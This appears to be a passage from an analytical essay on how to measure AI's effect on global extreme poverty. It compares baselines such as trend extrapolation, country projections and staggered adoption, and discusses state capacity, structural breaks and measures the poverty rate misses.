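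Progress in health and farming had also slowed before AI could have much effect. Mahler and Wadhwa (2026), in *Global Progress*, find that cereal yields, child survival and childhood vaccination are all improving at their slowest pace on record. Of the 20 other indicators they examined, only university enrolment, mobile subscriptions and internet use are improving faster than before. Extending the old trends in health and farming would therefore set too high a standard for judging AI's effects.

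#### State capacity

A state that can collect taxes, enforce contracts and run clinics is better at turning growth into lower poverty. AI can detect tax fraud or flag suspicious government contracts, but Rethink Priorities argues that such tools work only where officials want to use them against powerful people. South Korea and Taiwan industrialised with civil servants who were independent of business but in constant contact with it. Software could make an official harder to bribe, but it's less clear how it would build that kind of relationship with business.

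Governments were also getting worse before AI tools became common in public offices. In the World Justice Project's 2025 index, which Rethink Priorities cites, the rule of law weakened in about 68 per cent of countries, up from 57 per cent the year before. AI may speed up the decline by making surveillance cheap, and may also raise the price of minerals such as cobalt and rare earths, many of which come from badly governed countries. After Myanmar's 2021 coup, rare-earth mining for Chinese chipmakers boomed, and some of the revenue went to the military government.

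#### Elites' need for a productive population

Rulers have often paid for schools and roads because they needed workers, and workers could use that dependence to demand better government. Rethink Priorities argues that automation could weaken this arrangement. If machines can do the work, the powerful have less reason to educate the poor and can no longer be hurt by strikes.

Unlike the others, this cause operated throughout the period that produced the trend, so the record contains almost no evidence about what happens without it. The nearest precedent is a country whose government relies on mineral revenue and needs few people to extract the minerals. Rethink Priorities cites the Democratic Republic of Congo, which dominates the world's cobalt supply and remains very poor, but decades of war make it a weak test. Norway stayed well governed after finding oil, but its institutions were already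 strong.

The argument is a weak objection to using the past decline in poverty as a baseline, however, because without AI rulers would presumably have gone on needing workers. It matters to people who expect the decline to continue *because of* AI.

#### How far the pessimism goes

Rethink Priorities says the optimistic case holds only if geography is the main obstacle to development, AI does little damage to institutions, and factories or some replacement for them remain an option for poor countries. It doubts all three. But it mostly judges by whether poor countries catch up with rich ones, which is a harder standard than whether people leave extreme poverty. A family living on $2.70 per person a day can cross the $3.00 line after a better harvest, even if its country never catches up. In the surveys that Armentano and colleagues studied, most households that escaped poverty did so without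 changing sector.

Rethink Priorities does not estimate the size of any of these effects, and it leaves out superintelligence. Its list can help an analyst decide which parts of the historical record to distrust, but it isn't enough to calculate a baseline.

### Nine per cent in 2050

Suppose that in 2050, after 25 years of rapid progress in AI, 9 per cent of humanity is extremely poor. The UN expects a population of about 9.7 billion by then, so that would be about 870 million people.

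Carrying the 2000–13 trend forward gives a far lower figure. The rate fell from about 36 per cent to 15.6 over those 13 years, and 2050 is 37 years after 2013, so

*trend rate in 2050 = 15.6 × (15.6 ÷ 36)^(37/13) ≈ 1.4 per cent*

Mahler estimates that present country paths lead to about 15 per cent. The table compares the imagined outcome with both, and with today's figures.

| Baseline | Rate in 2050 | Extremely poor people | Apparent effect of AI |
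|---|---|---|---|
| Today's rate continues | 10% | 970 million | 100 million fewer poor |
| Today's number continues | 8.4% | 811 million | 60 million more poor |
| Present country paths | 15% | 1,455 million | 585 million fewer poor |
| 2000–13 trend | 1.4% | 140 million | 730 million more poor |

Even today's figure of 870 million people in poverty can be read as evidence of a great success or a catastrophe, depending on whether the analyst uses the poverty rate or the number of poor people.

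Neither of today's figures is a serious estimate of a world without AI, since using either means assuming that nothing else would have changed. The 2000–13 trend fails for the reasons above. The present country paths are the best of the four baselines because they reflect where poor people live, but they depend on stagnant countries staying stagnant for another quarter of a century. Kenny and Gehan's central forecast, in which such countries recover, gives a poverty rate of 2 per cent on the older, lower poverty line.

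If a fair range for the poverty rate in a world without AI runs from a little above 2 per cent to 15 per cent, then 9 per cent is in the middle, and an analyst in 2050 who saw that rate couldn't say whether AI had raised or lowered poverty. A rate of 20 per cent would be much easier to interpret, as would a rate near zero combined with rapid growth in countries whose economies had stagnated for decades.

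The choice of baseline matters well before 2050. The United Nations' *No poverty* projects that about 9 per cent of people will be extremely poor in 2030 on the "current trajectory". In the World Bank's 2026 projection, the rate rises by then. If the actual rate is 9.5 per cent, AI would look harmful against the UN's baseline and helpful against the Bank's.

### The case for keeping the trend

Forecasters often do better by asking how similar cases turned out than by reasoning through the details of the case at hand. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this taking the outside view. Detail makes a story more convincing, but each added step makes it less likely. For example, robots might learn to sew, become cheap, replace factories in poor countries, leave no other employer to take on the workers, and meet no response from governments. If each step has an 80 per cent chance given the ones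 before it, the whole story has a 33 per cent chance. The poverty trend at least reflects what happened with all the complications of the real world included.

Alarms about machines and jobs also have a poor record. In 1964 Congress set up a commission in response to worries about automation, but by 2000 the number of American jobs had more than doubled. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. Many readers took this as a forecast of unemployment, though Frey and Osborne were only estimating what machines could do. Ten years later unemployment was below 4 per cent.

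The detailed alternatives also disagree with each other. One model of AI in low-income countries projects a gain of about 1 per cent of output after ten years. In another, late adopters end up with a fifth of the income they could have had. A defender of the trend could reasonably say that analysts can get any baseline they like by choosing among such models.

#### How the trend has done

The same World Bank table allows a rough test of forecasting poverty by extending past trends. Between 1990 and 1999 the world poverty rate fell by about 1.7 per cent a year. Extending that pace would have predicted a rate of 29.5 per cent in 2013, but the actual rate was 15.6 per cent. Between 1999 and 2013 the rate fell by about 6 per cent a year. Extending that pace would have predicted 8.4 per cent in 2023, but the actual rate was 10.5 per cent.

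Both forecasts beat the assumption that the poverty rate wouldn't change, so the trend has some predictive value. But they missed by 14 and 2 percentage points. Even the smaller error amounts to about 170 million people, which would far exceed most of the effects economists now predict AI will have in poor countries over ten years. The trend may be good enough for a rough forecast, but it is far too imprecise to use as a baseline.

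Forecasts for the 2030 poverty goal disagreed more directly. Martin Ravallion calculated that if household spending per person in developing countries kept growing by 4.5 per cent a year, about its pace since 2000, only 3 per cent of their people would be extremely poor by 2027. *Is Extreme Poverty Going to End* (2017) re-examined the assumptions behind that result. *Growth is Dead Long Live Growth*, a chapter published by Japan's development agency, had already rejected the idea that all countries would grow equally fast. Because poverty was higher in slow-growing countries, the chapter projected that the decline would slow markedly after 2015, with extreme poverty barely falling below 8 per cent even in the most optimistic scenario. The world rate is now about 10 per cent, measured against a higher poverty line. In this one case, the people who looked at the details did much better than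 the people who extended the trend.

#### Structural breaks

The base-rate argument is weakest when the process that produced the record has changed, which statisticians call a structural break. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained one way this can happen. Governments had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some thought they could create jobs by tolerating higher inflation. Lucas argued that the pattern depended on what people expected. Once workers and firms expected inflation, they would build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs would disappear. A relationship measured under one set of rules isn't a safe guide to what happens under another, because people change what they do.

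The same applies to export jobs. In the 2000s, when shoppers in rich countries bought more shirts, firms hired more people in low-wage countries, and an economist could measure how many jobs each extra million dollars of sales created. If a firm can have robots sew the shirts near its customers, the same sales create few jobs in Bangladesh, and the old estimate no longer predicts hiring there.

This is a strong objection to using the trend to forecast a world with AI, but a weaker one to using it as a baseline, because without AI the firms would not have had the robots. Rejecting the trend as a baseline requires finding a break in it that AI did not cause.

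Global poverty seems to have risen above its earlier trend before ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. The World Bank's trend line is projected forward from 2013, and in 2018 the actual poverty rate was still close to it, at 11.2 per cent against a trend value of 11.3. Surveys covered only about half the world's population that year, so the match may be partly luck. By 2020 the actual rate was 11.4 per cent and the trend value 9.9. In 2022 the actual rate was 10.8 per cent and the trend value about 8.7, a gap of roughly 170 million people.

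The World Bank reports 243 million "missing" escapes from poverty for 2026, but about two-thirds of them were already missing before most people had heard of generative AI. Attributing the whole gap between today's figure and the 2000–13 trend to AI would therefore mostly measure the pandemic and the end of China's contribution. Counting only the growth in the gap since 2022 assumes that the gap would have stayed constant without AI, and there is no good reason to think it would have.

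### Why the effect will be hard to measure afterwards

Waiting for better data won't solve the problem, because AI affects every country, so there is no untreated group to compare against, as there is in a drug trial. A village in Niger where nobody has used a chatbot can still lose money because a relative abroad loses a job, or because investors have put their savings into American data centres. It can also gain from a vaccine that AI helped to design.

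Suppose two groups of countries have equal populations, and both would have had a poverty rate of 20 per cent in 2040 without AI. AI lowers the rate to 18 per cent in the group that adopts it early, but raises it to 21 per cent in the other group by taking away export work. Comparing the groups would suggest that AI cut poverty by 3 percentage points, but it cut the average rate across both by only half a point. If AI had instead lowered food prices everywhere and cut both rates to 17 per cent, the comparison would show no effect.

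Recent data are also becoming unusable as a record of the world without AI. The World Bank's long-run projections use growth from 2015 to 2024, nearly all of it before generative AI. If someone updates them in 2035 with growth from 2025 to 2034, the baseline will include whatever effect AI had in those years. If a country's income per person would have grown by 1 per cent a year without AI but grows by 2 per cent with it, its income after 25 years will be 28 per cent above the old baseline, while the updated baseline will treat the faster growth as normal.

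"Without AI" is also ambiguous. Banks and weather services used machine learning long before 2022. The phrase could mean a world where nobody invented any of it, one where AI stopped improving in 2026, or one where it arrived ten years later, as in Proenca's model. The last two are easier to describe and correspond to choices that governments might consider.

### Better baselines

#### Country scenarios

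Country-by-country projections, like those the World Bank already publishes, would be a better baseline than the global trend. Analysts could run a country's projection twice, with and without an assumed boost from AI, and the difference would be AI's predicted effect.

However, the result is very sensitive to growth. In a country with an average income of $4.00 a day and a Gini index of 0.4, 49 per cent of people are extremely poor. By the bell-curve formula, 24 years of growth at 1 per cent a year would cut the poverty rate to 37 per cent, while growth at 1.5 per cent would cut it to 31 per cent. Half a percentage point of growth is well within the usual error of a forecast, so researchers can't use a country projection to detect an AI effect of that size.

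Population figures are also uncertain. *The end of progress against extreme poverty?* relies on UN forecasts of rapid population growth in Africa, and *Demographic uncertainty and the future*, a reply to it, argues that these may be substantially too high. Nigeria's last census was in 2006, and later figures are extrapolations. If there are fewer Nigerians than the UN estimates, there are also fewer poor Nigerians, and the world poverty rate in 2050 will be lower than forecast for a reason unrelated to AI.

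#### Baselines fixed in advance

Analysts who choose a baseline after seeing the result can pick one that supports the conclusion they want. They could prevent this by publishing the baseline now, with its poverty line, price data, population figures and growth assumptions, and not changing it later. Medical researchers register trials before they begin for the same reason.

A fixed baseline goes out of date, however. The World Bank's March 2026 estimates relied on growth forecasts from January and, as the Bank pointed out, did not reflect later events. By June the conflict in the Middle East had changed the outlook for oil prices and growth. Anyone still using the March baseline would mistake that damage for an effect of AI.

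The remedy is to set the rule for adjusting the baseline in advance, along with the numbers. A group could commit to replacing the assumed oil price, rainfall and number of wars with the real ones, but to making no adjustment for anything that AI might plausibly affect. People would still disagree about which factors AI might affect, since it could change the oil price through the electricity that data centres use, or influence the course of a war. But they would be arguing about a written rule instead of a number that somebody picked because it suited them.

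#### Timing of adoption

Researchers can often estimate a particular tool's effect by comparing places that get it early with places that get it later. Suppose a government introduces an AI farm adviser in half of its districts in 2027 and in the rest in 2030. If consumption was growing at the same pace in both groups before 2027, and then grows by 9 per cent in the early districts and 6 per cent in the late ones by 2030, the adviser probably added about 3 percentage points. The late districts serve as the baseline, and they have the same weather and oil shocks as the early ones.

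This comparison works only until 2030, when the late districts adopt the adviser too. It also assumes that the government didn't start with the most promising districts, which governments often do. Choosing the early districts by lottery would remove that problem. Even then, bigger harvests in the early districts could spill over by lowering crop prices in the late ones, which would make the adviser look better than it is. Researchers can check for this by comparing late districts that trade with the early ones to late districts that don't.

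Comparisons like this don't show whether AI has reduced world poverty, but they are the most reliable evidence available about any one tool, and that is all a government needs to decide whether to pay for it. The least bad way to judge AI's effect on global poverty is to publish several country-by-country baselines now and report their range. If the observed poverty rate falls inside that range, analysts should say they can't tell whether AI had an effect.

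### What the poverty rate leaves out

Even a perfect baseline for extreme poverty would miss much of what AI might do to people's lives, because most of the workers at immediate risk already live above the extreme poverty line. The extreme poverty rate wouldn't change if the income of a call-centre worker's family in Manila fell from $10 to $5 per person per day, or if an accountant in Ohio lost a job and a house.

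According to the United Nations, only 16.7 per cent of unemployed people had some form of social protection in 2023, compared with 79.6 per cent of older people and more than half of the world's population.

The World Bank's Prosperity Gap would also register the loss in Manila. It is the average factor by which people's incomes would have to be multiplied to reach a fixed standard, originally $25 a day. Someone on $2.50 a day scores 10, someone on $5 scores 5 and someone on $10 scores 2.5, so the call-centre worker's fall from $10 to $5 doubles the family's score. The gap halved between 1990 and 2013 but has narrowed by barely 1 per cent a year since. It gives most weight to the poorest and very little to the accountant in Ohio, so analysts would also need employment and wage figures from rich countries.

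Ownership is harder to measure. Rethink Priorities reports that the United States and China have more than 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI. Poverty could fall everywhere while nearly all the income from AI went to shareholders in two countries, as in the trade model where the South became better off but fell further behind. The figures to watch are the share of national income that goes to workers and the share of AI profits that people in poor countries receive, though hardly anyone publishes the second.

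Political power may matter most in the long run, but no income measure captures it. In what economists call a developmental bargain, citizens accept limited freedom as long as the government keeps making them richer. Rethink Priorities worries that cheap surveillance would let rulers stay in power without making citizens richer. The effect could take decades to reach household incomes. In the meantime, a government could give every farmer an AI adviser by phone and use the same phones to track its opponents, and the poverty rate would reflect only the better harvests.
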